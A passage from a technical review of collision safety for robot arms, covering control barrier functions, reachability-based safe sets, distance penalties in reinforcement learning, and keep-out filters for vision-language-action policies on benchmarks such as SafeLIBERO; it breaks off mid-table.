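A better limit starts from the previous section's braking distance, v²/(2a), where a is now the hardest the arm can brake. This distance has to be at most h. Therefore

$$v \le \sqrt{2ah}$$

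An arm moving exactly at this limit brakes at a constant rate a until it reaches the edge. The previous section's formula for the permitted speed near a person reduces to the same expression when the person stands still and the reaction time is zero.

| h | Limit αh, with α = 10 | Braking needed to follow it | Limit √(2ah), with a = 3.33 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.10 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.26 m/s |
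| 3 cm | 0.30 m/s | 3 m/s² | 0.45 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.50 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.58 m/s |
| 10 cm | 1.00 m/s | 10 m/s² | 0.82 m/s |

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, derived this limit for teams of mobile robots, where a is the sum of two robots' braking limits. Their barrier function is the difference between the permitted and the actual approach speed:

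$$b = \sqrt{2ah} - v$$

The barrier function b depends on velocity as well as position. The safety filter enforces db/dt ≥ −γb³, where γ is a constant, by choosing the acceleration closest to the planned one while meeting this condition and the robots' acceleration limits. Because b is cubed, the filter hardly restricts a robot that is well below its permitted speed.

Lowering α is simpler. If the arm never exceeds 0.5 m/s, α = 6.67 keeps the required braking at or below 3.33 m/s². The arm then has to start slowing at h = 7.5 cm, twice its stopping distance, which may be acceptable on an uncluttered table.

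Ames and colleagues describe a more general method for robots whose stopping distance has no simple formula. The engineer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and the computer calculates the smallest value h would reach if the robot started that manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, this smallest value is a valid barrier function. For the arm at 5 cm and 0.5 m/s, it is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25 cm. The controller by Parma and colleagues uses a similar method near people, with an emergency stop as the manoeuvre.

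Many arms take torques instead of speeds as commands. A torque changes acceleration, so it has no immediate effect on dh/dt. Ames and colleagues handle this with an exponential control barrier function, which applies the condition twice. They define b = dh/dt + p₁h and require db/dt ≥ −p₂b. If h and b both start at zero or above, b stays there, and so h does too. With p₁ and p₂ both equal to 10 per second, the arm at 5 cm and 0.5 m/s again has to brake at 5 m/s², so this version doesn't solve the problem for arms that can't brake that hard.

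### An average or a condition at every instant

The linear hinge from the section on cost curves can be written as max(0, −h), measured in centimetres. Constrained reinforcement learning limits only the hinge's total per attempt, averaged over many attempts, whereas the barrier condition has to hold at every instant of every attempt. The hinge also does not depend on speed, so it is zero for an arm that is 3 cm outside the margin and moving fast toward the glass.

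The barrier condition can itself become a training cost, equal to the amount by which the arm breaks it:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; -\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\right)\right)$$

| Situation | Distance cost max(0, −h) | Barrier cost, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 3 cm, approaching at 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0.20 m/s |
| h = 3 cm, approaching at 0.1 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| h = −1 cm, standing still | 1 cm | 0.10 m/s |
| h = −1 cm, backing away at 0.1 m/s | 1 cm | 0 |

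Because the barrier cost slows the arm before it reaches the margin, the designer can use a narrower margin. With a 1 cm margin, an arm working 2 cm from the glass incurs no cost as long as it approaches at no more than 0.10 m/s. The linear hinge with a 5 cm margin would add a cost of 3 cm at every step of the same work, however slowly the arm moved.

The barrier cost also removes most of the incentive to move fast. If an arm approaches at constant speed v and stops at the edge of the margin, its total cost, with each step's cost multiplied by its duration, is v/(2α). That is 2.5 cm at 0.5 m/s and 5 cm at 1.0 m/s, so the faster approach has the higher total. Inside the margin, however, moving faster can still lower the total. An arm that passes the glass at a constant h of −1 cm incurs a cost of 0.10 m/s at every step, so going twice as fast halves the total.

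Hurova and colleagues' planner adds a penalty when clearance shrinks by more than a set fraction in one step. This penalty is a barrier cost in discrete time. In reinforcement learning, *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combined a barrier cost with a filter that corrected the policy's commands during training, and added a second penalty that grew with the size of the correction. The main comparison used a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area with obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test layouts in which the robot reached the goal.

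| Used in training | Filter on during the test | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalties only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than the policy trained with no protection. The filter had prevented the collisions that the policy's commands would have caused, so training did little to discourage those commands. The penalties accounted for nearly all the benefit, since adding the filter to them gained only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The gain was larger, 91.7 against 87.6 percent, when random disturbances pushed the robot. Yang and colleagues also got a humanoid robot to walk around obstacles and climb stairs without a run-time filter, but they leave tasks that involve handling objects to future work.

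None of these policies has a guarantee once the filter is off. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes barrier terms in a reward as a soft mechanism. Violations can still happen, particularly early in training or when conditions differ from those in training. The weight on the barrier term is also as hard to choose as any other penalty weight.

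### What the guarantee assumes

The proof of forward invariance relies on several assumptions, including accurate geometry. If the camera places the glass 1 cm further away than it is, the filter enforces the margin around the wrong surface, and the actual margin is 1 cm smaller than intended.

Errors in the rate of change matter less. Suppose the gap closes up to 5 cm/s faster than the filter calculates, perhaps because the gripper is carrying something heavy. The condition then becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh − 5, and if the arm starts safe, h can fall no lower than −5/α, which is −0.5 cm for α = 10 s⁻¹. A larger α reduces the intrusion but requires harder braking. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives general conditions for a slightly larger set to stay invariant under disturbances.

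An arm also never moves exactly as commanded. Singletary and colleagues assume that the motor controllers shrink any error in joint speed exponentially, at a rate λ, and prove that the real arm stays safe if λ is greater than α and it starts with some room to spare. In the simplest case, the room needed is the initial speed error times the largest possible gradient, divided by λ − α. Suppose α is 10, the clearance can change by at most 80 cm per radian, and the initial error is 0.2 radians per second. The arm then needs 0.4 cm of room if λ is 50 but 8 cm if λ is 12, so controllers that correct errors slowly call for a small α.

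Their allowance for jumps in the distance gradient is harder to reconcile with a crowded kitchen. It adds twice the largest gradient times the highest joint speed to the right-hand side of the condition. At 80 cm per radian and 1 radian per second, this adds 160 cm/s, so with α = 10 the arm would have to back away from anything within 16 cm. Yet their arm was never more than 11 cm from its surroundings in the two movements they plot. The successful runs presumably used a much smaller allowance or a much larger α.

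The proof assumes continuous control, but a computer picks a command and holds it for a time Δt. If h changes in proportion to the motion, one step leaves at least (1 − αΔt)h, which stays positive only when Δt is below 1/α. With α = 10, a controller that runs 100 times a second keeps at least 90 percent of h at each step. A policy that sends five commands a second is too slow, because from h = 3 cm it could hold the permitted 0.30 m/s for 0.2 s, travel 6 cm and end up 3 cm inside the margin.

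The distance also changes nonlinearly as the joints turn, which adds a small error at each step. Yang and colleagues prove that the accumulated intrusion is at most μ/(αΔt), where μ is the largest error in a single step. For a point 80 cm from a joint that turns at 1 radian per second, μ is about 0.004 cm at 100 steps per second, and the bound is 0.04 cm. At 20 steps per second the bound is 0.2 cm. The margin can absorb intrusions this small. A filter can also impose the discrete-time condition directly, by requiring the next h to be at least a fixed fraction of the current one, but the optimization is then usually no longer a quadratic program. Both methods cover only the moments when the controller acts, so the path between those moments needs a separate check.

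The arm has to start in the safe set, and the program must always have a solution. Both conditions can fail when people move around the arm.

### Moving hands and conflicting constraints

If the hazard moves, h changes even when the arm stands still. Chi and colleagues add this change to the condition:

$$\nabla h \cdot v + \frac{\partial h}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose a hand approaches the arm at 0.2 m/s and h is 3 cm. The gap may close at 0.30 m/s, so the arm may advance at only 0.10 m/s. If the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.2 m/s. A filter that uses only positions would let the arm advance at 0.30 m/s in both cases.

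Sometimes the arm can't retreat fast enough, and no joint movement can move its fixed base away from an approaching object. Chi and colleagues, who tested the method on a Franka arm, assume that nothing approaches the base. In a shared workplace, a person can easily walk up to the base, so the robot still needs the separation distances described in the previous section.

Two hazards can also produce contradictory constraints. If a forearm 12 cm thick is midway between two hands 20 cm apart, and the margin is 5 cm on each side, h is −1 cm for both hands. One constraint requires the forearm to move left at 0.10 m/s or more, and the other requires it to move right at least as fast. The program has no solution, although the arm could back out the way it came. Backing out doesn't satisfy the constraints because it doesn't immediately change either gap.

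When safety conflicts with the task, the usual remedy is to relax the task. The program in Ames and colleagues requires a measure of the remaining distance to the goal to shrink at a set rate, but allows a shortfall with a penalty. The safety constraint can't be relaxed, so the arm slows down or stops short of the bowl. Relaxing the task doesn't help with two hands. A barrier based on a backup manoeuvre works better, at least for a stationary scene, because the manoeuvre always satisfies the constraint inside the safe set.

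### Getting stuck

A filter can keep an arm safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If the glass is directly between the gripper and the bowl, the filter removes all the forward motion the policy commands, so the arm never reaches the bowl.

In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) worked out when this happens in the program that combines safety with a relaxed goal constraint. For a robot that can move freely in any direction, a stopping point can form on the obstacle's edge where the way to the goal points straight into the obstacle. Whether the robot stays there depends on the curvature of the obstacle and of the goal measure. The robot is trapped if every small slide along the edge takes it further from the goal, but it slips around the obstacle if some slide brings it closer.

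With a round obstacle and ordinary straight-line distance to the goal, the stopping point is unstable, and a slight nudge frees the robot. A flat wall traps the robot at the point nearest the goal, because moving either way along the wall takes it farther from the goal. Box-shaped keep-out zones therefore have this drawback, though they are convenient in other ways. A round obstacle can also trap the robot if the goal measure weights directions unequally. In one simulation by Reis and colleagues, the measure penalised sideways error six times as heavily as forward error, and robots that started on the far side of a circular obstacle got stuck on it.

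They fix this by rotating the goal measure as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the direction to the goal never points straight into the obstacle. With this change, all the simulated robots reached the goal. The proof covers one convex obstacle, a much simpler case than an arm moving among several objects. Singletary and colleagues use a cruder method in the fryer kitchen. If the arm gets stuck on its way to one point of a stored trajectory, the software moves on to the next point. Without such a method, the planner or policy has to choose another route, because the filter's calculation covers only the present moment.

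### Barrier functions and potential fields

Khatib's potential fields have the same weakness, and the two methods have more than that in common. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, proved that any repulsive potential U that grows without limit at the obstacle gives a barrier function:

$$h = \frac{1}{1+U} - \delta$$

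where δ is a small positive constant. The inverse-distance potential from the section on cost curves was 0.03 at 4 cm and 8 at 1 cm. Leaving out δ, these become 0.97 and 0.11, and an infinite potential becomes zero.

A potential field pushes the arm whenever the arm is within range of the glass, even if it is moving parallel to the surface or away from it, whereas a control barrier function filter acts only when the command would break the barrier condition. In one comparison, a simulated robot had to pass two obstacles, keeping half a metre from each. The potential field worked with a range of 1 m or 0.25 m, but the robot got stuck at 0.5 m and oscillated at 0.1 m. With the filter, the robot reached the goal without oscillating for every tested value of α, and its direct route changed less.

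Singletary and colleagues conclude that barrier functions perform better. Their result on when to intervene seems solid because it follows from the formulas. Their result on getting stuck depends more on the chosen layout, given what Reis and colleagues found. In another test by Singletary and colleagues, the filter stopped a drone safely in front of a wall, but the drone didn't reach its destination on the other side.

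### Computing which states are still safe

The barrier condition assumes that somebody has found a suitable h, and clearance alone is not suitable when the arm has weak brakes. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one. *CrossSafe* (2026) defines its value function as

$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi} \; \inf_{t \ge 0} \; h(s_t)$$

where s is the present state, including velocities, and s_t is the state at time t under policy π. In words, V is the smallest h that will ever occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, the robot will enter the forbidden region whatever it does. The states where V is zero or above form the largest set in which the robot can remain safe.

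For the braking arm, the safest policy is to brake fully, so V = h − v²/(2a) while the arm is approaching. When the arm is 10 cm outside the margin and moving at 1.0 m/s, V is −5 cm, so it is certain to enter the margin even if it brakes fully. V is zero exactly when v = √(2ah), so the square-root limit is the highest approach speed that a correct filter could permit for this simple arm.

Most robots have no such formula, so a computer divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards in time. It first sets V equal to h everywhere. Then it replaces each value with the smaller of h and the largest V that the robot can reach in one step, and repeats this until the values stop changing. With each round, V accounts for dangers one step further ahead.

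The main difficulty is the size of the grid. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so ten grid points for each would make 10¹⁴ states, not counting the positions of objects such as glasses. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) contrasts this with barrier programs, which run in real time on complex robots.

The simplest way to use V is a least-restrictive filter, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes. It does not change the policy's actions until the robot is about to leave the safe set, and then it applies the safest action. For the arm, this means full speed followed by full braking. Always applying the safest action would be worse, because such controllers never let V decrease, even far from danger, as *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026)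 notes. Control barrier-value functions avoid both extremes by applying the barrier condition to V, which lets V decrease, but more slowly as it nears zero.

Engineers can also start from an imperfect barrier function. The method in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) takes a hand-designed candidate, such as clearance, and repeatedly updates it using reachability analysis until it stops changing. The updates still require a grid or something similar.

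A neural network can replace the grid. It learns V from recorded or simulated steps, much as reinforcement learning estimates future reward, except that V depends on the worst moment instead of a sum. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) builds on work that uses such values as barrier functions. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a learned value during training to decide at each step whether a VLA policy should improve its task reward or its safety. But a learned V is an estimate, and it is probably least accurate in dangerous states that the training data rarely include. If it is too high there, a filter based on it will intervene too late.

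## Do policies trained on distance costs keep safer clearances?

Training with a distance penalty can make an arm keep wider clearances in simulation, at least on a simple reaching task. Hao trained an arm with and without the penalty and measured how far its end stayed from two obstacles. The gap was about five times wider with the penalty. Studies of VLA policies usually count collisions or broken safety rules instead of measuring the gap.

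### Two pillars the policy cannot see

Hao's simulated Franka Panda has to reach a goal behind two upright pillars, each 21 cm tall and 30 mm in radius. The straight line to every goal passes through at least one pillar. The policy receives only the position and velocity of the arm's end and the position of the goal. Because the pillars stand in nearly the same place in every attempt, the policy can learn roughly where they are by trial and error. The pillars can drift by up to 15 mm, and Hao sometimes makes them thicker, but the policy can't detect either change.

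All training used 30 mm pillars. Each step inside a pillar incurred a penalty of 0.2, and one group of policies also had the proximity penalty, a squared hinge with an 8 cm margin. Hao trained 30 policies per group from different random seeds and tested each on 50 goals, with pillars of up to 55 mm. The table gives the rate of safe success, defined as reaching the goal without entering a pillar.

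| Pillar radius | Without proximity penalty | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

With the training pillars, policies trained with and without the penalty did about equally well, and the difference of 1.8 percentage points could easily be chance. But the average minimum clearance was 9.6 mm without the penalty and 47.9 mm with it. A safety test that used only the training pillars would have missed this difference, although making the pillars 5 mm thicker cut safe success by a quarter for the policies trained without the penalty.

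Training with the proximity penalty didn't make the arm give thicker pillars more room. The policy's inputs don't include the pillars, so it follows the same path whatever their size, and each extra millimetre of radius reduces the clearance by a millimetre. At a radius of 55 mm, the average clearance was down to 22.9 mm, and the arm entered a pillar in 5.3 percent of attempts.

The version without the proximity penalty also lacked a penalty for rising above the pillars. To check whether this mattered, Hao removed only the horizontal proximity term, and safe success with the thickest pillars was again very low, at 7.5 percent. The arm never rose high enough for the height penalty to apply.

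A trained arm is unlikely to keep the whole margin. In a smaller test with ten policies per setting, margins of 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm produced clearances of about 25, 37, 47 and 57 mm. The arm kept roughly 60 percent of the margin because the squared hinge penalty is small near the margin's outer edge, while a longer path takes more steps. Doubling the penalty's weight raised the clearance to 68 mm and almost eliminated collisions, but three of the ten policies then never learned to reach the goal.

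Even at the standard weight, the extra clearance lengthened the average path by 19 percent, from 0.48 m to 0.57 m. The arm also reached only 84 percent of the goals at the far edge of the target area, compared with 98 percent elsewhere, and Hao didn't find out why.

### Would a larger collision penalty do the same?

A penalty of 0.2 per step is small and may have given the first group of policies too little incentive to avoid the pillars. Hao tested this by multiplying the penalty by 25 and by 50, training ten policies at each level.

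| Collision penalty per step | Proximity penalty | Clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 9.6 mm | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | No | 9.9 mm | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | No | 17.3 mm | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

A collision penalty of 5 made no clear difference. A penalty of 10 helped somewhat, presumably because the pillars drift during training and an arm that skims them sometimes collides. But the benefit was unreliable, as only two of the ten policies stayed above 50 percent safe success with the thickest pillars, whereas all 30 policies trained with the proximity penalty did. An even larger collision penalty might work better, or it might discourage the arm from reaching at all.

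The result also held for two other learning algorithms, SAC and TD3. Their policies kept clearances of 54 and 64 mm with the proximity penalty and about 8 mm without it. Training was less dependable, though. For each algorithm, two of the 20 policies trained with the penalty mostly failed to reach the goal. These failures lowered average safe success with the original pillars below that of the policies trained without the penalty.

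These comparisons are well controlled, but the problem is very simplified. Hao counts a collision only when the end of the arm enters a pillar, so the elbow could pass through one without being counted. The pillars also aren't solid, so an arm that enters one can continue to the goal. Hao acknowledges that this partly explains the steep fall in the first table, since cutting through a pillar carried little penalty. Because the pillars always stand in nearly the same place, the policy would have no way to avoid them in a new layout.

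Hao didn't test two obvious alternatives. One is constrained reinforcement learning, with a limit on either collisions or proximity. The other is varying the pillars' size during training, which Hao left out in order to test the policy on sizes it hadn't been trained on. A policy trained with only a collision penalty on pillars between 30 and 55 mm would probably learn to stay clear of the thickest ones. That might be enough for an engineer who knows the likely range of sizes.

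### Distance as an input

A policy can also receive distance as an input without being trained on a distance cost. In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) gave a policy the distance to the nearest obstacle and the direction in which that distance grows. Their reward penalises the remaining distance to the goal and doubles this penalty during a collision, but it has no cost for being close to an obstacle.

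Some versions add a direction term, which rewards the arm for moving in a blend of the directions toward the goal and away from the nearest obstacle. The direction away from the obstacle gets more weight as the arm gets closer to it, as in Khatib's force field. But the term doesn't penalize an arm for being 1 cm from an obstacle if it moves in the recommended direction, so this isn't a clearance cost either.

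In simulation, a seven-joint Franka arm had to reach targets among ten randomly placed spheres. The table shows the share of 100 attempts in which the arm reached the target without a collision.

| What the policy knows about obstacles | Without direction term | With direction term |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of the spheres | 35% | 64% |
| Distance and direction at the arm's end | 62% | 75% |
| The same, at the arm's end and four other points | 56% | 78% |

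Only the input differs within the left column, where distances were much more useful than the spheres' coordinates. In the second and third rows, only the reward differs, and the direction term added 13 and 22 points. The first row is harder to interpret because the version with the direction term also received coordinates measured from the arm's end, which is a more convenient form. Adding four measuring points made little difference within either column, given the number of attempts. Ikeshima and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

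The four distance-based policies also ran on a real arm without further training. With two fixed obstacles, the policies reached the goal without contact in 40 to 70 percent of attempts, but ten attempts per policy are too few to rank them. The single camera couldn't see behind the obstacles, which caused some of the collisions.

Hao also tested the input and the proximity penalty separately, and found that the input alone didn't help. When the policy received the pillars' positions and clearances but was trained without the penalty, it collided in 13.5 percent of attempts with the original pillars and 83.1 percent with the thickest. These rates weren't significantly different from those of the policies without the input. With both the input and the penalty, the rate was at most 1.2 percent.

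The two studies don't really conflict. Ikeshima and colleagues moved the obstacles in every attempt, so a policy could hardly succeed without usable information about them. Hao's pillars didn't move, and the policy already had their approximate positions. It probably lacked an incentive to go further around them, though Hao didn't test that explanation.

### What do SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA penalise?

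All three methods train VLA policies with a safety signal separate from the task reward, but none uses a measured distance on a robot arm.

| Method | Safety signal at each step | Does it worsen as the gap shrinks? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | A cost of 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule, otherwise 0 | No |
| *SafeDojo* | A network's estimate of the probability of contact | Only if the network expects contact |
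| ShieldVLA | A danger score that a vision-language model assigns to each image | Yes, as far as the model can judge |

SafeVLA's rules are for a mobile household robot and cover things like corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment. SafeVLA trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

SafeDojo avoids real collisions during training by having the policy practise inside a video model that predicts the camera view after each group of eight actions. One network scores the predicted images for task success, and another predicts contact from the video model's internal state and the proposed actions. The researchers trained these components on 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of four tasks, with collisions in half of the attempts. The contact network assigns a higher contact probability to a step with contact than to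 one without 91 to 97 percent of the time. Its training labels record only whether contact happened, and the researchers list the missing proximity information as a limitation.

Several methods were compared on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm moves household objects near an obstacle. All the methods started from the same VLA policy, trained on collision-free demonstrations. The last column averages the published results for the 16 tasks.

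| Training method | Task success | Safe success | Attempts without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 61.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| WMPO, a video-model method with reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

Comparing PPO with SafeVLA nearly isolates the effect of the safety cost. SafeVLA's share of collision-free attempts was about 10 percentage points higher than PPO's, and its task success was no lower. SafeDojo's safe success rate was 8 points higher than SafeVLA's, but it avoided collisions only slightly more often, so most of the gain came from finishing more tasks.

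In a second test of the same policies, the obstacles were further from the target but in the arm's path. SafeDojo and SafeVLA had almost identical safe success, 49.6 and 49.5 percent, and SafeVLA had slightly more attempts without a collision. The gap was much larger on real Franka arms, where SafeDojo had 70 percent safe success, compared with 36 percent for SafeVLA and 10 percent for the starting policy. Each policy made only 50 attempts on the real arms, ten on each of five tasks.

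SafeDojo's result also depends on the initial weight on safety, even though training adjusts this weight. On one task, starting at 0.2 gave a safe success rate of 58 percent, while starting at 0.6 gave 26 percent. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, which leaves little time to correct a poor starting value.

### Contact against proximity with everything else fixed

Tayal and Nambi, who developed ShieldVLA, compared a contact signal with one that includes proximity. For the second signal, a vision-language model scores every training image on a few questions. In the Franka task, these ask how close the arm is to the obstacle and whether the two overlap. A simple statistical fit, based on records of which attempts included something unsafe, then converts the scores into a single number that is positive for safe images and negative for unsafe ones. The method requires no distance measurements,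 and the robot doesn't need the vision-language model after training.

The comparison replaced this graded signal with a contact signal of +1 normally and −5 during a collision, and kept the rest of the method the same. In the table, an attempt succeeds if it reaches the goal with no safety violation, and the cost is the average total cost per attempt.

| Simulated task | Success, contact signal | Success, graded signal | Cost, contact signal | Cost, graded signal |
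|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor navigation, TurtleBot | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past a cylinder, Franka arm | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

On the Franka task, the graded signal nearly doubled success but nearly tripled the average cost. Tayal and Nambi explain that with only the contact signal, the method treats too many states as unsafe, so the policy gets little practice at the task. A policy that acts cautiously also has few chances to cause harm, which would explain the lower cost with the contact signal alone.

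With the contact signal, performance dropped sharply on two of the four tasks, dropped slightly on a third and improved on household fetching, although the paper describes a collapse on three. Across three training runs with the graded signal, success on the Franka task had a standard deviation of 3 points, so the 20-point difference there is probably real. But the experiment compares contact with a model's estimate of proximity, and the two signals also differ in scale.

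A separate test with a simulated car suggests that the model's image scores are a fairly good substitute for the true distance to the nearest obstacle. A policy trained on the true distance succeeded in 38 percent of attempts, and one trained on the image scores succeeded in 32 percent. Their costs were also similar, at 1.13 and 1.30.

How the algorithm uses the signal seems to matter as much as the signal itself. When Tayal and Nambi replaced ShieldVLA's switching between reward and safety with a weighted penalty everywhere, as in PPO-Lagrangian, success on the TurtleBot task fell from 54 to 33 percent. Success was about as low with the contact signal, even though the policy with the weighted penalty still had the graded signal.

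ShieldVLA also did better than SafeVLA on the Franka task, with 45 percent success against 34 percent and a cost of 3.50 against 13.4. The two methods differ in both the signal and how they use it, so this doesn't show that a proximity signal is better than a rule-based cost. All of ShieldVLA's results so far come from simulation.

### A danger score that gave no warning

Scores computed from images can reduce accidents even when they don't predict them. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tested this with simulated cars by adding scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description, to PPO-Lagrangian. One score gave the car a bonus when the scene resembled descriptions of good driving. Another measured resemblance to descriptions of danger and helped set the weight on safety. The cost still depended only on what the simulator recorded, such as collisions.

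With the CLIP scores, the share of attempts whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 31.6 to 19.4 percent in the hardest traffic setting, but it rose from 14.0 to 32.7 percent in the easiest and hardly changed in the middle one. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since two sets of training runs with the same settings differed by about 8 points. Some of the improvement may also come from cars that barely drove, because 28.6 percent of attempts with the CLIP scores had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2 percent without them.

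The researchers tested whether the scores gave advance warning of collisions on a simulated racetrack by comparing scores shortly before a collision with those at other times. None of the scores rose in the 40 steps before contact, and the danger score tended to be lower. They didn't repeat this test in the traffic simulator, so the result doesn't fully explain the improvement there.

The danger score couldn't have given a timely warning, because the method averages it over a whole round of training before updating the weight on safety, which discards the timing. The score also had very little influence, and in 8,572 updates it never changed whether the weight was pushed up or down.

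The racetrack results also show why a low cost can mislead. None of the 1,000 test attempts completed the first of the track's seven stages, and the average cost rose almost exactly in line with the distance driven. Similarly, an arm that never leaves its starting position stays well clear of the glass, so a clearance or collision rate means little without the success rate.

### Learning from collision-free demonstrations

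A policy can also learn to avoid obstacles by imitating collision-free demonstrations, without being trained on a safety cost. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of these demonstrations in simulation. For each task, a person marks a few key poses of the gripper, and a motion planner generates many paths through those poses and around the obstacles. This takes 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for demonstrating by remote control. People then screened the results, leaving 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of 40 tasks.

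The team then fine-tuned eight VLA policies on these demonstrations. In the hardest hand-avoidance tests, the simulated hand holds an unfamiliar object in an unusual pose. For π0.5, the best of the eight policies overall, they compared training on 50 and 500 demonstrations per task.

| | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% |
| π0.5, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% |
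| Motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene | 87.0% | 0% |

This comparison changes only the amount of data, but the effect is small. The benchmark normally uses 150 attempts (five tasks, ten attempts at each, and three training seeds), so the difference in collisions is about four attempts. Success rose by 2.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds, 6.1 points for the policy with more data. Cui and colleagues conclude that more data improves both safety and performance, but these figures support that only weakly.

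The choice of starting model made a much bigger difference. With the same demonstrations, OpenVLA never succeeded in these tests, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 0.7 percent of attempts. Problems other than collisions were the main cause of failure even for π0.5, and they ended nearly 40 percent of its attempts. In the failures the team examined, arms often hesitated or swung back and forth until time ran out, got stuck in postures they couldn't continue from, or picked up the wrong object.

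π0.5 seems to react to obstacles instead of just copying detours. Its demonstrations had curved around obstacles, but it moved straight to the target when the obstacles were removed from the table. In another tabletop test, however, rearranging the objects raised its collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 percent, a larger increase than changing the camera angle or the background caused.

The planner only had to keep the arm from overlapping an obstacle, so a demonstration that passed very close to a hand could still qualify. Engineers could easily make the planner keep several centimetres away. A policy trained to imitate those demonstrations might then learn a useful clearance without a distance cost, but testing this would require measuring the clearance, as Hao did, not just counting collisions.

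## How well do keep-out filters protect objects around language-driven arms?

Filters that check a policy's actions against a keep-out zone prevent most collisions in simulation, but none prevents all of them. On SafeLIBERO, the unfiltered policy π0.5 leaves the obstacle undisturbed in about 20 percent of attempts. Filters raise that to between 70 and more than 90 percent, depending on how much of the arm and the scene they cover. With most filters, the arm finishes the task without disturbing the obstacle in only 50 to 60 percent of attempts.

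### From a camera image to a corrected command

Hu and colleagues call their filter AEGIS. Suppose the instruction is to put a bowl on a cabinet, and a red milk carton stands in the way. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the object most likely to obstruct the arm. An object detector, Grounding DINO, then draws a box around the carton in the image. The software uses depth readings from two cameras to map the carton's visible surface as a cloud of points in the workspace. To remove stray readings, it drops the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster of the rest. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the cluster.

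A second ellipsoid, 12 by 24 by 22 cm, covers the end of the arm. AEGIS measures the gap with a plane that touches this ellipsoid. The distance from the plane to the carton's ellipsoid can't exceed the true gap, so a badly chosen plane can only make the filter more cautious. As the arm moves, the software turns the plane to keep the measured distance close to the true one. It then applies the barrier condition with α = 10 per second and finds the nearest acceptable command. This last step takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2 percent of each control cycle.

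Hu and colleagues also built SafeLIBERO, the benchmark from the SafeDojo comparison. It adds a household object as an obstacle to each of 16 tasks from an older benchmark, LIBERO. The obstacle is close to the object the arm has to pick up at Level I, and in the arm's path at Level II. Each task has 50 random layouts per level, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

When the policy could both move and rotate the gripper, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free attempts from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. A collision doesn't end an attempt, but avoiding one often helps the task, because a toppled obstacle can hide the target and the arm can get stuck against an obstacle it has hit. Long tasks, most of which involve moving two objects, were the only group where success fell, from 54.3 to 46.3 percent.

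### Why the guarantee did not prevent every collision

Hu and colleagues prove that the end of the arm will never hit the obstacle if certain assumptions hold, yet 31 percent of the filtered attempts still included a collision. The assumptions can fail if the model names the wrong object, the detector marks the wrong part of the image, or dropping a fifth of the points leaves part of the obstacle, such as a mug's handle, outside its ellipsoid. The filter also doesn't guard the forearm or elbow, so either can hit something.

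Three later teams reran AEGIS to compare it with their own filters, in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026), *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), and *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026).

| Who ran AEGIS | What counted as a collision | Collision-free | Safe success |
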